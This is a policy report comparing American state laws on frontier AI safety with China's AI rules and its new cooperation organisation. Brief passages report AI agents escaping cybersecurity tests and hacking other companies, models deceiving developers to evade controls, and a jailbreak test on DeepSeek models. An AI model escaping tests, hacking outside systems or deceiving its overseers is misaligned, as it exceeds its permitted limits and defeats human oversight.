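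An analysis for the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

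The lawmakers acknowledged that the idea came from the companies. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks "as an industry best practice". But they thought some developers reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics. These include how they decide that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside assessors, how they protect unreleased weights and how they manage the risks of using their own models internally. Companies' frameworks already covered many of these topics, but SB 53 legally requires developers to follow their frameworks and lets the state's attorney general sue if they don't. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements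 about catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

The stopping rule in the Seoul commitments did not become a legal requirement. Companies had agreed not to release a model whose risks they considered intolerable. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model, but it does not forbid any release. A stopping rule in a company's own framework binds the company for as long as it stays in the framework.

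### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. That version was closer to SB 1047. It banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. It replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original act covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in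 computing, but the final version uses California's definition of the models covered.

The wording of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves little doubt that it borrows from California's SB 53. It lists the same ten topics in the same order, and it repeats SB 53's finding about companies' voluntary frameworks with only a few words changed. Both laws also define a catastrophe partly by crimes that a model might commit, including "theft by false pretense". That is the usual Californian name for the offence, but New York's criminal code treats it as a form of larceny, so someone drafting a New York law from scratch would be unlikely to choose the phrase.

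New York's law is stricter than California's in a few ways. A developer has to describe its framework "in detail", a phrase California's law lacks, and report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write further rules. Large developers have to register with it, disclose their main owners and share its costs.

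The rewrite also removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. MultiState notes that the final act leaves out whistleblower protections and the outside audits that earlier drafts included.

At the signing, Hochul's stated reason for following SB 53 was that the leading technology states should have a common benchmark. This also helps developers, because they can use one framework for both states. New York cannot have copied SB 53 because of its results, since the law was not yet in force when Hochul made the deal.

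### Illinois adds auditors

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026. The state's lawmakers had been working from California's text for months. A February bill, listed as the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), used the full title of California's law and proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute.

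Politicians described SB 315 differently depending on their audience. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) calls it "modeled after similar laws in California and New York". The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that Illinois had an opportunity to lead the nation.

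Both descriptions are fair. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same ten topics and includes the same phrase, "theft by false pretense". But Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, and the developer must post a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

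Illinois's audit clause became law two years after Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, and it seems to come from that bill. Both require the auditor to assess a developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and the lead auditor to sign and certify the results. Illinois may instead have taken this wording from an early draft of New York's act.

Illinois requires developers to provide an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries for directors. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also mistakenly describes these requirements as going beyond California's law, which already includes all of them.

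The three laws are probably similar by design. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as what "appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". Their sponsors work together, and in September 2026 they published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which asks developers to negotiate a framework for slowing down together, with outside verification. The lawmakers had already turned one set of company promises into law, and they asked for another because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

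### The three laws compared

Only California's law is fully in force. The others start on 1 January 2027, with some of Illinois's duties a year later.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
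| Who has the full set of duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| What they publish | A framework, and a report on each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same as California, plus audit reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audits | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 |
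| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other governments' rules accepted | Federal, for incident reports only | Federal, for incident reports only | Federal, for the whole act, if the federal rule also requires audits |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with sales of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Smaller companies that train a model above the threshold must also report serious incidents, but the penalty clauses cover only large developers and set no fine for smaller ones that fail to report.

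All three states define a reportable incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury from losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

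In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from cybersecurity tests and hacked other companies. If such an incident hurts nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage, the developer has to report it only if the agent also deceived the developer in this way, which lawyers could dispute for a long time. A state with a 72-hour reporting deadline could therefore still first learn about the incident from the news.

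None of the three laws treats compliance with a foreign rule as compliance with state law, although lawmakers have considered it. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to do this for companies that signed the EU's code of practice. Unlike SB 315, a separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would do much the same for any developer that agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. If a state passed such a provision, EU rules would have a formal role in American law.

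### Washington's attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 its allies in Congress put a ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures that year, almost 150 of which became law.

President Trump then tried an executive order, signed on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law alone, so the order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and refer them to a new litigation task force at the Justice Department. Commerce was also to write rules that could cut off broadband funding to states with certain AI laws. It missed its deadlines, as Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April. The delay held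 up the Federal Communications Commission, which was not due to consider a national reporting standard until 90 days after the list came out.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits Trump's order with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or roll back AI laws. But the order did not stop the three frontier AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

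In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would make the three states' approach national law and displace state laws. Developers would report safety incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and auditors licensed by the center would check large models. If the act passed, a company policy from 2023 would have become national law in a few years. But Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and Congress was deadlocked in September, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

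### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The process was confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked the White House to publish the framework behind it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

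On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, use. Each company agreed to four steps:

1. Adopt internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. Give an internal team enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems.
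3. Have an outside party evaluate these controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board review progress.

The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Londono, at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation but said it left some questions open (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

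The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies and the White House's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold the first board review. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them.

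The accord could have auditors working at the companies a year before Illinois requires them. That would be useful even without penalties, because few firms have experience auditing frontier developers. But Illinois specifies what the auditor can see and who can read the report, while the accord's published deadlines require only that a company hire an auditor.

State law may make some of the accord enforceable, though the federal government did not. California bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company announced that an auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had, the state's attorney general could sue. Failing to hire an auditor would be harder to punish, because a broken promise was not necessarily false when the company made it. The accord also could not replace the states' rules on incident reports. A federal document can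 do that only if its reporting requirements are at least roughly equivalent, and the accord's four steps include no reporting requirements.

Developers signed a similar but vaguer pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, in the UK in early December. King Charles had invited them to a meeting in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, which runs conferences on relations between Britain and America, drafted the text. According to LaCasse, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The ten principles say that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control, and also cover fairness, dignity and the environment. It is unclear whether they bind anyone. They came soon after the American accord and share several signatories with it, but there is little sign that one text came from the other, because the principles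 set out broad values and contain nothing as specific as an auditor or a board review.

### Can a company just rewrite its promises?

All three state laws let a developer change its framework, including to drop a promise it does not want to keep. If the change is material, the developer has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to have outside experts test the safeguards before it releases any model that can help a novice make a dangerous virus. Its new model has that ability, and testing would take two months. If the company releases the model without the testing, it has broken its framework and faces a fine of up to $1 million in California. If it first deletes the promise, it can legally release the model the same day and explain the change later. It still has to publish a summary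 of its risk assessment, and of how far outside evaluators were involved, when the model comes out.

Companies have loosened their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its original promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready, and the law did not prevent the change.

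These laws could make frameworks worse by encouraging companies to make vaguer promises. A company that promises to test every model "for at least six weeks" breaks the law if it stops after five. A promise of "appropriate testing" is harder to enforce, so a cautious lawyer will recommend that wording. New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail" should help, particularly if the state's new office writes rules on how much detail it expects. The office can also require companies to report more than the statute lists, because it sets its own reporting rules.

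The best-developed defence of the state laws is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It argues that lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes so fast. If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the technical expertise. Companies must disclose the evidence behind those practices, and the government checks it. Lawmakers can then use the results to write better rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports compulsory transparency as a starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

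If the purpose of these laws is to gather evidence, a reasonable answer to the complaint that companies write their own rules is that a rewritten framework is evidence too. Anthropic's change was public, so anyone could compare the two versions and judge the reasons. Before 2026, a company could have changed its policy without explaining why. A legislature that fixed detailed tests in 2023 would probably have chosen some that are useless now.

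California relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services summaries and incident reports, but no power to inspect a developer or test a model. Whistleblowers may tell the state when a company is lying, but the state cannot investigate by inspecting the company itself. Singer and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

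Illinois's audits supply some of the missing verification. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests its framework describes, which makes mock compliance harder. But the auditor checks the company against the law and the company's own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass the audit with a dangerous model.

### Has any government abroad copied the state laws?

There is no clear case so far of SB 53 inspiring a law in another country. Singer and colleagues name New York and Illinois as places it has inspired, but they name no foreign country. They expect many governments to face the same questions, such as how to know whether a developer has tested a model properly.

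Schwab and colleagues' survey of twenty middle powers offers some indirect evidence that they have not copied California's SB 53. New York and Illinois both adopted SB 53's compute-based definition of a frontier model, so a foreign law copied from it would probably do the same. Of the twenty, only the EU and South Korea use such a definition, and both passed their laws before California did. A government could still have borrowed the idea of a compulsory framework without the definition, or be drafting a law now.

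The spread within the United States has been limited too. Three of fifty states have such laws, and Duball reports that state legislatures are now concentrating on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine nevertheless calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers release the same models across the country. This is certainly true of published documents, and it applies abroad too, because people in other countries can read a framework on a company's website. Foreign governments therefore get the disclosures SB 53 requires without passing a law, which gives them less reason to copy that part of it.

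Foreign governments do not get the incident reports, which California, Illinois and New York keep confidential. California and Illinois list who may receive them: their own legislatures, governors and state agencies, and the federal government. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", which might be broad enough to include a regulator in Brussels or Seoul. A foreign government that wants to be sure of hearing about incidents will need its own reporting law.

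## What has China borrowed from abroad, and what does it export?

China had binding rules for generative AI by August 2023, two years before the EU's duties for frontier models took effect. Those rules mostly control what a chatbot can tell the Chinese public. Chinese guidance on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came later, closely resembles foreign texts and is not binding. China mainly exports technology: networks, cloud services, openly released models and the training to use them. Thirty-eight countries, including China, have joined an AI organisation China founded in July 2026, but there is little sign that any other member has copied China's AI laws.

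### Binding rules about content

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, writes most of the binding rules, often with other ministries. Its first AI rules took effect in March 2022 and cover recommendation algorithms, such as those that pick the next video a user sees. A company whose algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register it within ten working days of launch. Rules on "deep synthesis", China's term for software that generates or alters media, followed in January 2023, and interim measures on generative AI in August 2023.

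A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public goes through roughly these steps:

1. It checks its training data for illegal content, tests the model's answers and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the regulator's provincial office, along with its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office tests the chatbot, and the national office reviews the result.
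4. If the chatbot passes, the regulator adds it to a public list. A company that builds an app on a registered model needs only a simpler local registration.

The regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document that explains what counts as passing. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of another set of questions, which it should not answer. To stop companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything, the document adds ordinary questions on subjects such as Chinese history and politics, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them.

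The 31 risks range from subverting state power to discrimination, theft of business secrets and inaccurate answers. None is about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Elsewhere, the document told companies to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for people using models to make malware or weapons, but it set no test for any of this. A recommended national standard replaced the document in November 2025. The standard is officially voluntary, but a company that ignores it is unlikely to get its chatbot registered.

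Content control and frontier safety use some of the same tools, such as filtering and training models to refuse requests. But their goals differ, so a chatbot that refuses every question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests might still explain how to grow a dangerous virus.

The interim measures cover only services for the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company can train a model, use it internally or sell it abroad without registering it. California's SB 53, by contrast, also covers internal use.

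Since September 2025, Chinese companies have had to label AI-generated content with both a visible mark and machine-readable data hidden in the file. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added the law's first mention of AI. It commits the state to monitoring AI risks and strengthening supervision, but does not require developers to run any particular test.

| Document | Does it bind companies? | Does it address frontier dangers? |
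|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms (2022) | Yes | No |
| Rules on deep synthesis (2023) | Yes | No |
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Yes | No |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Yes | No |
| TC260's security requirements for generative AI (2024) | Not formally, but registration depends on them | In a brief warning, with no test |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | No | Yes |
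| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | No | Yes, in detail |

### Advice about frontier dangers

TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, the main national guidance on AI risks. The first version, from September 2024, already described a future in which AI acquires resources on its own, copies itself and tries to take control from humans. The second version, published a year later, lists the danger that people could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It recommends that humans keep the final say over AI systems and be able to stop them. It also suggests grading AI systems by how people use them, how capable they are and how widely they have spread.

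Like the EU's code of practice, the framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But it gives only general advice to developers, service providers and users, and doesn't require any of them to set risk limits or report to a regulator.

A more demanding Chinese text came from outside the government. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets out six steps for developers, from identifying risks to governing them, and two kinds of limit. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend its development or deployment. The Seoul commitments had a similar rule.

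The Shanghai researchers also tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for help with biological and chemical weapons. These results are from 2025, and models have become far more capable since, particularly at hacking. No law requires Chinese developers to repeat the tests on newer models or to stop if a model fails.

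### Where the ideas came from

Chinese drafters have openly borrowed from abroad before. When officials presented the draft of China's privacy law in 2020, they said it drew on useful practices from international organisations and other countries. The law closely resembles the EU's GDPR, including fines set as a share of turnover.

China's content rules for AI have mostly domestic roots, which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment traced in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). The rules on recommendation algorithms go back to 2017, when state media attacked Toutiao, a popular news app, for letting an algorithm decide what people read. Even the name "deep synthesis" came from a Chinese company, Tencent, which promoted it as a more neutral term than "deepfake". Chinese scholars who advised on the rules followed foreign debates, but the generative AI measures also require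 loyalty to "core socialist values", a requirement that did not come from the European Union.

In 2023 scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a broad AI law, which might have brought China's rules closer to the EU's. The draft would have required permits for AI on a "negative list", an approach China already used for foreign investment. The government dropped an AI law from its legislative plan in 2025.

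The evidence of foreign influence is much stronger for frontier safety. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first international AI safety summit, in November 2023, ten months before TC260 published its first framework. The declaration already named cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI, including self-replication, help with weapons and deceiving its developers. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments that May. In December, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed domestic safety commitments. Like the Seoul pledge, these promised testing and transparency, but they did not include the limits on intolerable risk that were central to it.

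This evidence of contact and timing is weaker than a drafting record. TC260's wording also partly suggests a domestic source. Western texts usually refer to "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" weapons, while TC260's "nuclear, biological, chemical and missile" is the language of China's own arms-control policy. The drafters may have put a foreign concern into familiar terms, or they may have consulted arms-control officials who already had the same concern.

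The ideas are also partly Chinese. Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Xue Lan, who leads a government expert committee on AI governance, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. Chinese guidance later echoed the article's warnings. So a Chinese text and a European one may resemble each other because both drew on the same group of scientists.

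### The Beijing effect

China's influence abroad has come mostly through what it builds. *The Beijing Effect* (Erie and Streinz, 2021) explains this influence as a combination of push and pull, and rejects the popular theory of "digital authoritarianism", in which China exports its technology, values and system of government as a package. Chinese companies push their products abroad with help from the Digital Silk Road, a huge Chinese effort to build fibre-optic cables, antennas and data centres in developing countries. The pull comes from host governments, which want affordable networks and "data sovereignty", meaning control over data inside their borders. Some also imitate how China governs data.

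Chinese practice can shape how another country handles data even if that country's parliament copies no Chinese law. Suppose a government buys a national data centre and a network of street cameras from a Chinese supplier. The contract determines where the footage is stored, who can search it and which other equipment will work with the system. Officials then write their procedures around that system, and the next supplier's equipment has to be compatible with it.

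The Beijing effect starts with governments that want what Chinese companies sell, whereas the Brussels effect starts with companies that want European customers. Erie and Streinz base their account on legal documents and four years of fieldwork, mainly about Pakistan. They think host governments get less control than they hoped for. The Chinese state keeps varying degrees of power over the companies that run the equipment, which makes data sovereignty "illusory".

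According to Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), Huawei and other Chinese companies are important suppliers of the technology that several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America use for AI. Their products are often cheaper and quicker to install than Western ones, though some allegedly contain back doors for spying. Basu thinks the companies' role as suppliers gives China some leverage over technical standards for the equipment.

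Chinese exports such as cables and cameras have little to do with frontier AI safety. A government that buys them may end up handling data as China does, but the purchase gives it no reason to require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

#### Cloud services

A Chinese cloud company could extend the Beijing effect to AI by renting out computing power and models together. The customer would depend on the supplier for updates, prices and perhaps the choice of model. Malaysia's experience suggests that there is demand for this, but that it has limits. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips and a DeepSeek model, then withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later, after they drew attention in Washington.

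Chinese companies can easily keep China's content rules out of the cloud services they sell abroad. The interim measures do not apply there, so a company can leave out the keyword filter. Chinese firms are used to running separate products for different markets. ByteDance, for example, has Douyin for China and TikTok for other countries. In Bradford's terms, the rules are divisible. A foreign customer may therefore come to depend on a Chinese supplier without being subject to anything like China's AI regulation.

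#### Open-weight models

A model with open weights is different, because anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Basu points out that a Chinese model might censor subjects such as the right to protest wherever people use it. If the developer trained the model to avoid those subjects, that behavior is in the weights people download, whereas a filter on the developer's own website is not.

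This is probably the clearest case of a Chinese AI rule having effects outside China. It works more like the Brussels effect than the Beijing effect. A developer trains one model to satisfy the Chinese regulator and releases it worldwide because making a second version is not worth the trouble. The controls can therefore spread without foreign governments wanting them or even knowing about them.

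They can be removed, though. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions it had avoided, and released the new version openly. Other users can do the same, but most won't.

Chinese models used abroad may come with censorship but without strong safety measures. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models using a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. The US government wants other countries to choose American AI, so it had an interest in DeepSeek performing poorly, and DeepSeek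 has since released newer models. Still, the tests illustrate how a developer can do a lot of work on controlling political content and much less on preventing help with weapons or hacking.

#### Training programmes

China also trains officials and engineers from developing countries. At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years, according to Caixin Global. If all the places went to members of China's new AI organisation, each of the 37 members other than China would get about 27 a year. Xi also promised an AI weather-warning system for thirty countries and AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

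That is enough to reach many of the officials who might write a small country's AI rules. They could take Chinese guidelines home as a template, which would be learning or imitation rather than coercion. So far this route is only plausible. Confirming it would require finding a law whose drafters attended a course and used what it taught them.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, along with a thirteen-point plan for governing AI internationally. The plan, reproduced in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good". Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, at a ceremony attended by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. WAICO is not part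 of the UN, but *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

The headline of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) slightly overstates how new the organization is. Governments set up the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, although it had no founding treaty.

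#### Who has joined

The founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kenya, South Africa and Serbia. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists six members that are former Soviet republics: Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

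Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November the official total was 38, according to the foreign ministry's daily briefing, as reported in Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

In May 2026, Basu wrote that developing countries had not yet backed the institutions China was proposing. Within two months developing countries had signed on, but signing did not commit them to much.

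#### What the agreement does

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. The agreement's purposes are to make AI available to everyone, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between countries with AI and those without it, and deal with AI's risks together. It covers only civilian AI.

WAICO's functions are mostly practical. It is meant to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, help members build expertise, support research and open-source software, and work with the UN and other international bodies. It is also meant to "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, which is closer to regulation.

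A Council of all the members makes decisions, and a Secretariat supports it. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 38 members, a quorum is 26, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted. Any country can apply to join, but the Council must approve it. Members can leave with at least a year's notice.

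Members pay on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO can also earn money from joint projects and accept contributions from companies, individuals and others, if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese technology company could therefore help fund a body that matches governments with technology suppliers. The Council would have to decide whether that was a conflict of interest.

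The agreement needs only three ratifications to come into force, and it is one short. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November in a one-sentence decision (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

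Magliveras worries that if other countries are slow to join, one member could end up deciding alone. With three members, two make a quorum, and one of those two could abstain. The organisation can start quickly because the threshold is low, but at first it could be little more than an arrangement between China and Russia.

#### Could it set standards?

The RCC, an organisation of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. Magliveras imagines WAICO issuing legally binding principles without a new treaty, and these principles could then influence discussions at the UN.

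Chinese officials have described a much more modest body. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, list its three priorities as building expertise in developing countries, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. Technical standards are not among them. The officials say joining will not stop a country from working with others or put "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development.

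This restraint makes sense because developing countries are unlikely to join a body that threatens to restrict their use of AI, but it also makes WAICO a poor way to spread frontier safety rules. Magliveras's account of the agreement describes no provisions for inspecting models, checking a government's enforcement or penalising a member that ignores a standard, whereas the aviation system depends on all three kinds of provision.

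WAICO could still influence standards if its members used it to agree on common specifications and then wrote them into their purchasing rules. It could also help members prepare joint positions for the UN, as Basu expects, or for the formal standards committees where China is already active. At the Shanghai conference, Guterres called for countries to recognise each other's standards for testing models and identifying risks. WAICO would contribute to frontier safety if it took up that proposal, but it has not announced plans to do so.

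### Members that follow European law

If WAICO members were adopting China's approach to regulation, their own AI laws should look Chinese. In the best-documented cases they look more European:

| Member | Signed | AI law or bill | Foreign influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 16 July 2026 | Law in force since January 2026 | Bans very close to the EU's |
| Vietnam | 31 July 2026 | Law in force since March 2026 | EU terms in an early draft |
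| Brazil | 16 July 2026 | Bill, which the Senate passed in 2024 | EU-style risk levels, after a study of more than thirty countries |
| Kenya | 16 July 2026 | Bill, in the Senate since February 2026 | Duties similar to the EU's, but no proof of copying |

All four wrote these texts before WAICO existed, so we cannot use them to judge how membership will affect later laws. They show that a government can follow the EU on legislation and China on cooperation. Serbia may have to do this because it is a candidate to join the EU, and new members have to adopt EU law.

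Kazakhstan is especially keen to work with both China and the United States. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office and, according to Xinhua, hopes WAICO will become a leading institution for global AI. His government has also joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules.

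Brazil sent a minister, Esther Dweck, to the signing, as a photograph in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows. Her portfolio, management and innovation in public services, has little to do with the AI bill but fits an organisation that offers technology and training.

### Is China exporting a regulatory model?

Basu argues that China wants other countries to govern AI as it does, with the state firmly in control. China co-chairs a UN group on building AI expertise, made up of about eighty countries and UN bodies, and in 2024 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution that linked AI with development and national sovereignty. The United States has meanwhile withdrawn from several bodies that promoted an open internet. All this is decent evidence of what China wants, but supporting the resolution does not oblige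 countries to adopt Chinese rules such as chatbot registration.

Basu, who is critical of China's aims, attributes the spread of internet controls mainly to politics within each country and does not see it as simple copying of China. Governments in Iran, Russia, India and Indonesia increasingly block content, shut down the internet or monitor what people do online, much of which China did first.

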